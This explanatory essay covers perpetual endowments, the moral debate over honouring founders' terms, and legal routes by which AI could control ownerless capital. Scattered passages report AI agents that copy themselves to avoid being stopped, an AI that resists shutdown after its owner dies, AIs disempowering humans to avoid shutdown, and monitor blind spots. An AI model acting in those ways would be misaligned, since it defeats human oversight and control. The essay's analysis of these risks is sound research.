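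Some long-term funds have survived but grown slowly or shrunk. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to invest for 200 years. After inflation, one fund grew 76-fold and the other 35-fold, or about 2% a year. Wellington Burt, an American businessman, left a fortune that stayed in trust for almost a century. Branwen calculates that it fell from roughly $400 million to $100 million in today's money. It lost about 1.5% a year during one of the longest economic booms in history, although nobody confiscated it and the trustees paid out little.

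## Whether the living should obey a founder's terms

Wellington Burt's family waited almost a century for his fortune because his will delayed the payout and the law required his trustees to obey it. Whether the law should have required this is a moral question that European writers were debating before Burt was born.

The argument for obedience goes like this:

1. An owner may attach conditions to what she gives.
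2. That power survives her death.
3. So everyone who later holds the property must comply with her conditions, however long ago she set them.

Suppose a widow gives her watermill to a parish on condition that the rent is used to feed travellers. If she dies a week later, the parish should still have to honour the condition. On this argument, the condition should still bind the parish if a new bridge is built fifty years after that.

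Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, connect the argument with an old theory of natural rights, which holds that people may do what they like with wealth they create by their own work, including passing it on. Locke and Grotius both held this view, although they thought parents had to provide for dependants first. In the modern libertarian version, the right to use up property while alive implies a right to control it forever. On this view, because the widow could have destroyed the mill, nobody can object to the conditions she attached when she left it to others.

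### Conditions on a gift

The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley accepted a natural right to bequeath what one had personally made, but he pointed out that people own much that they did not make, above all land. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, likewise based property on the right of producers to what they have produced. Even if the widow built the mill, nobody produced the forty acres of meadow. The natural-rights argument is therefore weakest for land, which founders endowed most often.

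Mill was willing to enforce many of a founder's conditions. In his essay "Endowments" (1869), he objected to gifts that made land impossible to sell, and to some that did harm. His example of a harmful gift was the dole, a handout of money to all the poor in a particular place, which he thought could demoralise a whole neighbourhood. Even in such cases, he wanted the state to stay close to the donor's wishes, for instance by spending the money on a school for poor children.

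A giver can also relax a condition while she is alive. If the bridge opens in the widow's lifetime, the parish can ask her to let it feed somebody else, and she may well agree. Once she dies, nobody can release the parish, so her terms bind it more tightly than they did before. Mill made a related point in an 1833 essay on corporation and church property, where he objected to treating what a man intended on a single day as a rule for centuries, when nobody could know whether he would have kept to it the next morning.

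### Whether the power survives death

Adam Smith questioned the second premise in *Of Justice*, the first part of his lectures on jurisprudence, which survive as students' notes. He found wills odd because a will takes effect only when the owner is dead and no longer has any right to the property, and the heir has no right to it before then. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist, had tried to solve this puzzle by appealing to the immortality of the soul, an explanation Smith found whimsical.

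Smith's own explanation was that we like to carry out a dead friend's last requests, and imagine how distressed we would be, in his place, to see people ignore them. This feeling made it natural to let a man choose his immediate successor. But Smith thought it absurd to let an owner control land "to the end of the world", because the feeling does not extend to strangers who died centuries ago and because the earth, he said, belongs to every generation.

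The puzzle about wills is less of a problem for the waqf than it looks, because İskender endowed his house in Istanbul while he was alive and plainly had a right to it. His defenders could say that he gave up the power to sell the house and passed on what was left. On this view, later managers never received the power to change the terms, so nobody has taken it from them. This is a good reply to the point about timing, but it doesn't settle whether any owner, alive or dead, should be able to remove a power from everyone who comes after him.

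In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, Lam (2019) argues that anyone who defends rights to wealth after death must also explain why the dead should not have political rights, such as the vote. He argues that no principled defence succeeds, and he calls the institutions that enforce these wealth rights morally illegitimate.

If a woman cares as much about her political party as about her favourite charity, nobody thinks officials should go on counting her vote for two hundred years because she left instructions. One could answer that she was allowed to give away her money while she was alive, but never her vote. That explains why she can leave her niece £100 and not a vote, but not why she should go on deciding how the £100 is spent, which is the part of an endowment that most resembles voting.

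Lam's argument also counts against ordinary wills, which many people would be reluctant to give up. But we can honour wills without supposing that the dead have rights. Living people want to know that their children will get the house, which they can know only if courts carry out the wills of people who have died. This is a reason to honour recent wills, and it gets weaker as a will gets older.

### What the dead may ask of later generations

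Turgot's article "Foundation" (1757), written for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, is the best-known attack on the view that the living should obey a founder's terms. Turgot, who later became France's finance minister, used "foundation" to mean any fund set up to serve a purpose forever, such as running a hospital or saying masses.

Turgot doubted that founders knew enough to do good even in their own time. He thought Spain and parts of Italy had more poverty than other places because free relief was so plentiful there. That is weak evidence, since poor regions might also attract more charity. His better argument is that society's needs would change even if a founder chose well, the managers stayed honest and inflation never eroded the value of the funds. He wrote that Europe was covered with leper hospitals although leprosy had become almost unknown, and that such places lasted because some people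 profited from them and because governments were slow to act even when everybody agreed they were useless.

Turgot concluded that "ignorant and short-sighted individuals" had no right to bind generations not yet born. He added that if everyone who ever lived had been given a tombstone, people would eventually have had to knock the tombstones down to find land to plough.

Turgot's tombstone argument assumes that endowments accumulate faster than they disappear. In Ottoman Anatolia they apparently did not, perhaps because theft, decay and confiscation removed some of them, as Turgot wanted governments to do. The better an endowment is protected against these losses, the more his argument applies to it.

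Turgot's remedy has its own dangers. He thought private bodies should not exist "a moment after they have ceased to be useful", and he left the government to judge when that was. Henry VIII could have used the same principle to justify seizing the monasteries' property. To guard against rulers like him, Mill wanted the state to redirect old endowments only to permanent purposes, so that ministers could not spend the money whenever they were short of funds.

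By the time Sir Arthur Hobhouse published *The Dead Hand* in 1880, the argument had moved from founders' rights to their competence. Hobhouse, an English lawyer, complained that the law had "committed a vast power to fortuitous and irresponsible hands". He asked what anyone could expect of ordinary people's wills if the plans of even the noblest founders became unsuitable with time. A writer in The Spectator took his thesis to be that the will of the dead should not interfere with the advantages of the living, and thought he might have put it a little too strongly.

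Some of the famous examples are more silly than harmful. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* describes Victorian trustees who had to give the poor green clothes because the donor's name was Greene, and grey ones for a Mr Grey, but the poor still got clothes. The Mullanphy trust in St Louis was a more serious case. Its founder left money in 1849 to help travellers going to settle the West. By 1900 hardly anybody needed it, but changing the trust's purpose took seven court cases over more than thirty years, even though American courts had the doctrine of cy-près.

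A defender of obedience can still say the trust wronged nobody. St Louis had no claim on the founder's money, and a gift with a useless condition leaves the city no worse off than no gift. This argument is stronger for a merchant's fortune than for land, which would have existed without the founder. It also assumes the founder would not have given the money on looser terms.

### Gifts, experiments and a fifty-year limit

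A different defence of founders' terms depends on that assumption and appeals to consequences. Donors will give more if they trust that people will follow their terms. And if many donors are free to try their own ideas, some will find something a government would never have thought of or would have refused to pay for.

Mill defended the second point against Joshua Fitch, who had investigated abuses of English charities. Fitch suggested making it illegal to leave money for public purposes except through a body under public control. Mill replied that progress needs "variety, not uniformity". He mentioned a man whom the newspapers had mocked for leaving money for an animal hospital. Mill thought the hospital would be valuable, not least for what it could teach about human disease, but that no majority would have voted for it.

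An endowment is useful as an experiment only if somebody can act on the result, and under static perpetuity nobody could officially end it. Mill therefore wanted the state to respect a founder's terms for a limited period, perhaps fifty or a hundred years, and then be free to change them.

Turgot preferred voluntary associations whose members paid subscriptions and could stop paying if they disliked the results. The town of Bayeux had used one to find work for its beggars. Subscriptions solve the problem of useless purposes because members stop paying when the need ends. They are less suited to Mill's animal hospital, which might have taken decades to prove its worth and would have had to persuade sceptical subscribers every year.

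How much a founder would mind a time limit on her terms depends on how heavily she discounts later good works. If she values each year's good works a fixed percentage *d* less than the previous year's, the share of the endowment's value to her that comes after year *T* is (1 − *d*)^*T*. If her terms lapse after fifty years, the share that comes after the lapse is (1 − *d*)^50.

| Yearly discount | Value after 50 years | Value after 100 years |
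|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% |

At a discount rate of 3%, the fifty-year limit puts 22% of the endowment's value to its founder at risk. She would not lose all of that, because whoever takes over in year fifty-one might choose a purpose she would also have liked. A realistic founder should also discount for the chance that her endowment will be stolen or confiscated before then.

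She could also respond by spending the capital. An endowment of £1 million that earns 3% a year can pay out £30,000 a year forever, or about £38,900 a year for fifty years. The limit might then get the money to charity sooner without reducing what she gives.

A time limit would have spoiled much of Dilgüşa Hatun's plan. She wanted prayers for her soul, and there is no obvious reason she should have valued a prayer in 1800 less than one in 1700. İskender might have cared less about a limit, because he wanted to house himself, his wife and his children, and fifty years would have covered most of the people he knew. So a limit would probably discourage gifts for remembrance and prayer more than gifts to protect a family or feed the poor. Turgot, who thought vanity was often a founder's only real motive, would have counted that as an advantage.

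The historical evidence on whether limiting founders' terms discourages donors is thin. The Spectator answered this worry by pointing to the Reformation, which began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with "a very rich harvest of them". This shows that people will keep giving after a spectacular confiscation, but the new donors were mostly Protestants giving to causes that a Protestant government approved of, and they may have felt safe. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune from the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, is a better example of a donor who did not need perpetuity. He thought perpetual trusts wasteful and designed his foundation to close after his death. But we cannot infer from one willing donor how many others a compulsory limit would put off.

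The law already limits other rewards in this way. In a fuller set of student notes, in the Online Library of Liberty's *Lectures On Jurisprudence*, Smith discusses the exclusive right that inventors and authors then had to sell their work for fourteen years. He disagreed with people who claimed that a book should belong to its author's heirs forever. He thought fourteen years was a sensible encouragement because a good book would earn a lot in that time and a bad one very little.

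An endowment's income does not depend on how useful the endowment is. A useless inn with good farmland behind it gets the same income as a useful one. A time limit for endowments, unlike one for patents, therefore has to end the bad ones as well as reward the founders of the good ones.

If the living obey founders in order to encourage future donors, they are entitled to ask how much obedience that takes. A donor today would probably not give less because a court had altered a deed from 1570. This doesn't settle whether the limit should be thirty years or a hundred, but the living would have to announce it in advance, since donors who gave on a promise of perpetuity could fairly complain if the living imposed one later.

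### When the last donor dies

Pendergraft (2021) asks in *Assessing the Perpetual Charitable Trust* whether the wishes of the dead matter more than the needs of the living. In practice, a trust's managers may put their own preferences ahead of both.

In the Philanthropy Roundtable volume, Heather Higgins argues that foundations should have limited lives because she believes firmly in following donors' wishes. She argues that even a sincere trustee can reinterpret a purpose until the donor would not recognise it, and that this becomes more likely the longer a foundation lasts. She imagines a donor who wanted to strengthen the nation through immigration, followed by trustees who think the nation needs less of it. Her opponent, Michael Joyce, also wants trustees to respect the donor, but he would rather fight for control of foundations than have the government limit their lives.

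Turgot expected managers to lose interest even if nobody disputed the purpose. He wrote that a visitor who enters a hospital ward for the first time is overcome with pity, while the staff walk about chatting. Because their income is guaranteed, they don't need to earn it by effort. Inspectors would not help, because they would grow lazy too and need inspectors of their own.

Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, tested something close to this on American private foundations. He combined data on their donors with a large archive of the foundations' tax returns, and looked at what changed when the last living donor died. Overhead, measured as administrative expenses relative to grants, rose by about 12%, and the share of assets spent each year fell by about 7%.

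Both figures are proportions of the earlier amounts. Suppose a foundation with $100 million makes grants of $5 million a year and spends $500,000 on administration. If its assets stay the same and both of Galle's averages apply to it, grants fall to about $4.6 million and administration rises to about $515,000. The foundation keeps nearly all of the money it no longer grants, rather than spending it on administration.

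Galle argues that the donor's death caused these changes. The timing of a death is fairly random, so a foundation whose donor dies in March is probably much like one whose donor lives until the following year. He concludes that once the donor is no longer watching, managers run the foundation for their own comfort and security. He therefore favours keeping or raising the legal minimum that foundations must pay out, and closing loopholes for donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which a donor recommends grants.

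The random timing of a donor's death rules out many other explanations, but not other effects of the death itself. A donor may leave the foundation more money. In the example, a bequest of $7.5 million would lower the share of assets spent by 7% even if the managers spent as much as before. A bequest would not by itself raise overhead relative to grants, so the two results together are more convincing than the fall in spending alone. But overhead could also rise for an innocent reason, if the foundation now has to pay someone for work the donor did for free.

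The founding documents presumably did not change when the donors died, so written terms seem to be a poor substitute for a living person who cares whether anyone follows them. The managers in Bursa who borrowed from their own waqfs took more obvious advantage of a founder's absence. The American change is smaller, and the foundations may still have kept to their donors' purposes, since a foundation can give less money to the same causes.

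The study also cannot show what happens a century later, or whether the public lost out, because a living donor may have bad ideas and a cautious manager may save money that somebody needs more later. A fifty-year limit would not remove the problem, because many donors would die long before it expired.

Galle's results leave it unclear why a manager might hold on to money after the donor dies. A living donor can catch a lazy manager, and she can also answer a conscientious one who asks what to do about something the deed did not foresee. Once she dies she can do neither. A selfish manager might then hold on to the money to protect his job, while a loyal one might do so because he has nobody to ask.

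## Ways AI could control capital with no living owner

An AI that manages a dead person's money would have nobody to ask for guidance, like a trustee after the endowment's founder has died. But somebody usually inherits the money and can replace the manager, whether human or AI. The money becomes ownerless only if no living person can claim it or change the manager's instructions.

An AI could come to direct money in three main ways:

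| Arrangement | Who could change the instructions | Who could sue | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI manages money for a living owner who has stopped checking | The owner, at any time | The owner could sue the AI's supplier; people the AI harmed could sue the owner | The owner |
| An AI carries out fixed instructions inside a trust, foundation or company | Anyone with power under the founding documents or the law, such as trustees, members or a court | Beneficiaries, members or an appointed enforcer; outsiders could sue the trustee, foundation or company | The people or purpose named, if any |
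| An AI holds title itself | The AI, or anybody able to alter its software | If the law allowed AI ownership, people with claims could sue the AI | Whoever or whatever the AI's goals favour |

Suppose Nora, a retired engineer, has £10 million in a brokerage account and lets an AI trade it. She doesn't look at a statement for twenty years, but she still has all the powers of an owner. She could sell everything tomorrow, and if she became too ill to manage her affairs, a court could appoint somebody to act for her.

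If an owner moves money into a trust, the deed can require the trustee to follow an AI's decisions. A company's rules could do the same. How much control living people keep depends on what the documents and the law let them change.

### Whether an AI can own property

AI systems cannot legally hold assets today, as Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026). In June 2026 the law firm Trowers & Hamlins reported that English law does not recognise an AI as a legal person and that Parliament was not considering any proposal to change this.

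An AI can control money it does not own. Anyone with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, regardless of who legally owns it. According to Pearson, some platforms let people create agents that hold cryptocurrency, keep no activity logs and copy themselves when somebody tries to stop them.

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills to ban it since 2022, and lists bans in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, disagrees about North Dakota, because its legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person". The disagreement has little practical effect for now, since AI systems had no rights in any of these states even without a ban. The bans mainly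 stop judges from recognising such rights later.

They also leave a large gap. Corporations are still legal persons in Idaho and Utah, and AI Frontiers points out that the bans don't address whether an AI may run one. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would narrow the gap by voiding any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager. It would also bar AI systems from owning land, intellectual property or financial accounts. But a human director could presumably still approve whatever the AI recommended.

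Argentina may let companies own assets and sign contracts without any human shareholders. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create these companies, which he calls "non-human corporations". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, found that even the most autonomous kind of company in the draft would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

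The bill separately defines an "automated company" as one that uses algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Having no staff does not make such a company ownerless, because it can still have shareholders who can remove the AI and take the money.

In August 2026, after criticism, the government's leader in the Senate said the government would amend the bill so that somebody was always responsible for an automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that this could be a human or a legal person. Another company might therefore qualify, and the amendment would then guarantee a responsible human only if a human were responsible for that company too. The bill was still in committee at the start of October, according to Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026).

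### Trusts with a purpose but no beneficiary

An ordinary private trust needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. *Pet Animals*, an article on providing for pets after their owners die, explains that American courts usually rejected gifts for particular animals, partly because no person or legal entity could enforce them. Such gifts could also break the rule against perpetuities, which limited a trust's length by reference to human rather than animal lives.

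Legislators later made exceptions. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, a trust can support an animal until it dies, and a trust for some other non-charitable purpose can last up to 21 years. The founder or a court appoints somebody to enforce the terms. A court can release money that the purpose does not need. Some states let purpose trusts last much longer.

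Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that these exceptions fit the reason for the old rule better than they seem to. In her view, the law required a beneficiary so that somebody with a legal claim would watch the trustee, not because of some general theory of human flourishing. If an appointed enforcer can do that job, the law can allow trusts for pets or for frozen human remains. Crawford thinks it would most likely also allow a trust to maintain an AI companion forever, which she treats as the limiting case.

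In England, the beneficiaries of a trust can end it and divide the property, even against the founder's wishes, if they are all adults and agree. An enforcer usually cannot do this and can only make the trustee follow the deed. Replacing beneficiaries with an enforcer therefore keeps the supervision but removes some of the living control. If the deed also required the trustee to follow an AI's investment decisions, the enforcer would have to make sure the trustee did so.

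Crawford worries that purpose trusts give trustees too much discretion and let founders' wishes displace people who would otherwise have had rights. She proposes stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much money a founder can commit. A time limit would eventually return the money to living people's control, and a cap would limit how much could be outside their control until then.

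Naming a beneficiary does not guarantee that anyone will supervise the trustee. Crawford's *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026) describes "silent" trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know about the trust. A beneficiary who does not know the trust exists is unlikely to sue the trustee.

### Companies without members

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to give an AI most of the practical benefits of legal personhood under existing law. A founder creates a limited liability company (LLC) and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The founder, who is the company's only member, transfers money to it and then withdraws. The company still owns the money and can sign contracts, but it has no human members.

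The withdrawal is the doubtful step, because many American LLC laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that a suitable operating agreement can avoid this, but Pearson notes that his claim is contested. A judge might well doubt that legislators meant to allow a company with no members. Two companies that owned each other would each have a member on paper, but a judge might not accept that either.

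Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied in 2018 that Bayern was right about the law and that the result was dangerous. LoPucki expected AI-controlled companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to arrest is an advantage. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so an AI could control a company undetected. A ban in one place would achieve little, because companies can move their registration and governments compete to attract them.

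Argentina's bill seems to strengthen LoPucki's point about competition, since Milei's government wants to attract AI businesses. The point about crime is less certain, because an AI with a cryptocurrency wallet can break the law without a company, and victims can at least sue a registered company.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Milei makes a similar point in defending his bill against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had objected that nobody can send an AI to prison. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), an official statement, Milei answered that if AI companies are riskier, it matters more that their victims can find assets to claim. He also expected such companies to be cautious, because bankruptcy would be like death for them. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) thought the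 bill would instead turn Argentina into a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

Pearson considers whether the threat of losing money would restrain an "untethered" AI agent, one whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution. The threat would work only if the agent lasted long enough to suffer the loss, cared about money and had assets a court could seize. Pearson expects most agents to want money, since they need computing power to run.

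It is harder to ensure that the penalty falls on whatever made the decision. An agent is a program that calls one or more AI models, and anyone with access can copy it or change its memory. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed an "algorithmic corporation" that would hold the assets and act by signing with a cryptographic key. But their design assumes a human owner on record, which an untethered agent does not have. An agent could also spread its business over many such corporations or act without one.

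The threat is also limited because an agent can lose only what it owns. Suppose an AI company takes a shortcut that earns it £60,000 but causes £1 million of damage, and it has a 20% chance of getting caught. If it owns £100,000, its expected loss is only £20,000, so the shortcut pays. It would need to own more than £300,000 before the expected loss exceeded the gain. A law could require AI companies to hold a minimum amount or buy insurance, but an insurer would need to know which agent it was covering and what that agent had done before.

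Pearson concludes that money could make a mostly well-behaved AI more careful but probably would not stop a malicious one. Holding assets might also make AIs greedier, and those that cared most about money would tend to end up with the most. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) favours strict liability for harm from AI, like the common law rule for keepers of dangerous animals, and perhaps compulsory insurance. This would not require AIs to own anything, but it works best when a court can find the AI's keeper.

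Salib and Goldstein have a more ambitious reason for giving AIs property rights. As Pearson summarises it, an AI with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them would expect humans to shut it down if they caught it, so it might try to disempower or destroy them first. If it could own property and make contracts, it could get much of what it wanted by trading.

Matthew Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it can lawfully buy materials and sell its services, stealing puts its future production at risk. A critic of his essay replied that property would help the AI make more paperclips, but property plus undetected crime would help it make even more. Barnett answered that people with very different aims mostly cooperate because their institutions make harming others unprofitable.

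Barnett's answer depends on courts being able to catch and punish the AI. That is most plausible while AIs are fairly weak, when they are also least likely to disempower anyone. AI Frontiers, which opposes blanket bans on AI personhood, concedes that a powerful AI might use property rights to accumulate wealth and political influence in ways that harm everyone else.

It is also unclear how AIs would become rich. Because people can copy AI workers cheaply, competition might push an AI's earnings down to little more than the cost of running it. Large AI-owned fortunes might then have to begin with human donors, as waqfs did.

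Even if property rights made AIs safer, they would not solve the problem of static perpetuity. Someone cheated by an AI company could sue it and collect damages, but the lawsuit would not give anyone the power to decide what the rest of its money was for.

### When an owner without heirs dies

Suppose that Nora has no relatives. She tells the AI to reinvest everything for a hundred years, and then she dies. Whether her £10 million becomes ownerless depends on where she put it:

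| Where Nora put the money | Who has a claim to it | Is it ownerless? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account, with no will | The state | No |
| Her own account, with a will | Whoever the will names | No |
| A trust that pays a charity after a century | The charity, eventually | No; a court can also intervene |
| A purpose trust with an enforcer | Possibly nobody | Only if no court or other person can change the terms or release the money |
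| A company with no members | Nobody, if the company is valid | Yes, if nobody can amend its rules |
| Cryptocurrency that only the AI can spend | The state or whoever the will names | Not legally, but nobody may be able to reach it |

If Nora left the money in her own account, the instruction to reinvest would normally lapse at her death, because an agent's authority ends when the client dies. In England the Crown takes the property of a person who leaves no will and no close relatives. American states take it by escheat, as medieval lords took land. If nobody told the broker that she had died, the AI might go on trading for decades, but the unclaimed money would still have an owner.

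A trust whose only instruction was to reinvest would probably fail, because it would have no beneficiary and no real purpose. The trustee would then hold the money for Nora's estate, and so for the state if she had left no will. Naming a charity would solve that problem, but English law generally stops charitable trusts from saving their income for more than 21 years.

The company without members is the clearest case of ownerless capital, if Bayern is right about the law. A creditor could still take what the company owed, and officials might dissolve it if it stopped filing reports or paying fees. Legislators could also abolish such companies, as they abolished family waqfs in Egypt. But if the possibility of a new law counted as living control, nothing could be ownerless. A more useful test is whether anyone already has the legal power to take the money or change the instructions.

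A legal claim to cryptocurrency might not be enough to recover it. A court could order the firm hosting the AI to switch it off, but if only the AI had the key, the money would be lost. The AI might also refuse to give up the key. Barnett describes an AI that serves a billionaire and, after his death, resists shutdown because it is still trying to do what he would have wanted.

Nora could avoid most of these problems by adding one clause to her company's operating agreement that lets a named friend change the AI's instructions and choose a successor with the same power. The AI could still reinvest for a century, but a living person could stop it.

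## Whether a faithful AI manager would outlast a waqf

Nora wanted her AI to follow instructions for a hundred years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution working towards the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

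Their argument has three premises. AI would let an institution store its founders' aims without losing any detail. The institution could then run on AI systems that reliably pursued those aims. And if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and arm it, no outsider on Earth could stop it. They claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. Their historical examples are governments, such as the Aztec empire and Nazi Germany, so the question for waqfs is how much of the argument holds for an endowment that has money but no army.

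### Asking a founder who has died

Waqfs could lose property when their deeds disappeared. Tenants' heirs claimed to own the buildings, and the Ottomans took land in Egypt when managers could not produce documents.

Digital copies would make accidental loss of a deed very unlikely. Suppose five data centres each hold a copy of the deed for the widow's mill, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in any year. If the losses are independent and somebody replaces missing copies every year, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. Over a thousand years, the chance is about 1 in 10 million.

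The calculation covers accidents but not fraud. A dishonest manager with access to all five copies could alter them in an afternoon. Courts that supervised waqfs dealt with suspiciously altered deeds as well as lost ones.

Even a perfect copy of the widow's deed would not show what to do once travellers stopped coming to the ford. Finnveden and colleagues point out that we cannot work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about new technologies, because they did not write down enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a future founder might leave a fuller record, in the form of a working computer copy of her brain. If that proved impossible, she could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with an AI, which would learn how she thought. Fifty years after her death, the AI might answer that she cared about hungry travellers rather than the ford, and that the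 bread should go to the new bridge.

But the AI would be predicting her answer, and nobody could check the prediction by asking her. Two AI systems that had studied the same conversations might disagree, as judges did when they read the same deed. They would probably disagree less often than the judges, because the stored conversations would contain much more evidence of her wishes than a page of standard formulas, but somebody would still have to decide which answer to accept.

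### A manager who never grows old

Some mutawallis stole from the waqfs they managed, and even honest ones had to be replaced when they died. In Sivas, about three-quarters of managers died in office. In *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014), Christiano describes replacing managers as a general problem for anyone who wants wealth to serve the same values for a long time, because each new manager's values differ slightly from the last one's. He thinks AI might solve this, because an owner could design a manager that shared the owner's values and keep it, or copies of it, indefinitely.

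Removing death might change a dictatorship less than a waqf. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Presumably rivals would overthrow most dictators anyway, a danger that waqf managers rarely faced.

An AI manager would differ from a mutawalli in several other ways:

| | Mutawalli | AI manager |
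|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A written deed | The deed and whatever the AI learned from the founder |
| Length of service | Usually until death | As long as somebody pays to run it |
| Private interests | A salary, relatives and friends | None intended, though training might produce some |
| Supervision | A judge, and relatives willing to sue | Courts and other AI systems |
| Mistakes | Different managers make different ones | Copies may all make the same one |

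Finnveden and colleagues accept that a single AI left to itself might not stay loyal, because it has to learn about the world to do its job and what it learns might change its values. They suggest resetting it often to a version that has passed thorough tests. If a job needs long experience, copies with less experience could supervise the manager and block anything dangerous. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, explain the problem to each in a different way and let them vote.

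Suppose nine copies vote on whether to sell the mill, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 1,100 votes. If the mistake comes from a flaw in their shared training, all nine will make it together, so the chance of a wrong decision is still 10%. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend voting only as a safeguard against random drift. A shared flaw could also harm many endowments at once if they all used the same model, whereas one thief in Bursa could rob only the waqfs he managed.

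Research on current AI gives some reason to worry about shared flaws. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several 2026 studies on training and supervising AI. *Teaching Claude Why* examines how well safety training carries over to new situations, which researchers cannot yet take for granted. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports some progress, as models generalised better from later training if they first learned to understand the written statement of how they should behave. *SLEIGHT-Bench* collects evasive transcripts that exploit blind spots in advanced AI monitors. Adding more supervising copies would not help if they all had the same blind spot.

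Managing an endowment would test an AI's safety training severely, because in year 300 the AI would face situations that nobody could have included in its training. But later models may not have the problems that the models of 2026 have. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this premise than of the other two, but still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

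Finnveden and colleagues are confident partly because they imagine an institution so dominant that it can stop others from using disloyal AI, and so can accept slow and expensive checks on its own. A private endowment would lack that power and would have to compete with other investors. If it spends half its income on supervising its manager, it will grow more slowly than a fund that takes the risk of not doing so. It also cannot halt technological or philosophical progress, which they mention as an extreme way for a dominant institution to avoid drift.

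### When the government wants the money

Honest managers could not save a perpetual holding from a determined ruler. Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, and Mahmud II's officials took over management of the great Ottoman waqfs. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* would be safe from such rulers because it would have more military and economic power than everyone else combined. It could deploy enough loyal AI systems to watch every person on Earth, although Finnveden and colleagues doubt it would need to.

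Nora's company would depend on the courts and police of an ordinary state, so their third premise does not help it. The company could spread its assets across several countries so that no single government could take everything, but each government could still take the assets within its reach.

An AI-managed fund might also be easier to seize than a waqf. Many of the judges and scholars who resisted the Mamluk sultans lived on waqf income, and Dedieu found that foundations survive because living people benefit from them. A fund with no staff and no beneficiaries would have nobody to protest on its behalf. A capable manager might reduce this risk by giving grants to universities, politicians or large numbers of voters, but the fund would then have less to reinvest.

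The state may change as AI becomes more capable. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises the "gradual disempowerment" argument of Kulveit and colleagues (2025). They think people could lose influence gradually, without any AI suddenly seizing control. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they had a reason to care what people wanted. If AI did the work and produced the revenue, that reason would weaken. Companies would need fewer human workers and decision-makers, and AI would produce more of the culture that shapes people's opinions. The result might be an efficient state in which citizens had no real part.

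Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, and gradual disempowerment could make a single endowment either more or less secure. A government that drew most of its taxes from AI-run funds might protect them against voters who wanted to share out the money. But it would also have less to fear from the public if it seized a fund. Bayezid II returned property his father had seized because he needed support, and a ruler with AI soldiers and AI tax collectors might not need any. Gradual disempowerment would therefore make it harder for ordinary people to end a perpetual holding, without making the holding safe from the state.

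Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe developments that reinforce each other but none that counteract them, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and thinks fear of what it might do could cause upheaval before it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

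The statute of 1279 fits this pattern, although Jedlička does not discuss it. Parliament and the king acted against the Church's acquisitions when, according to Raban, large gifts had already become uncommon. People might likewise restrict AI-run funds while the funds were still small. But Jedlička shows only that a forecast that ignores opposition is incomplete, not that the opposition would win, and licences and evasion soon weakened the statute.

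Tom Davidson makes a different criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds the most convincing versions of the story either depend on AI systems failing to do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, treating the loss of human influence as the default outcome even if AI obeys its users and developers.

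An ownerless fund does not fit easily into either of Davidson's categories, because its AI could do exactly what the founder wanted while no living person held the power. Davidson could answer that an AI that serves the dead at the expense of the living is not doing what people want. That is a reasonable use of the words, but then training an AI to obey its user would not be enough to prevent the problem.

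### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks that owning the capital in an AI economy is unlikely to keep humans in charge unless they deliberately act to prevent their disempowerment. He compares humanity with the landowning aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players.

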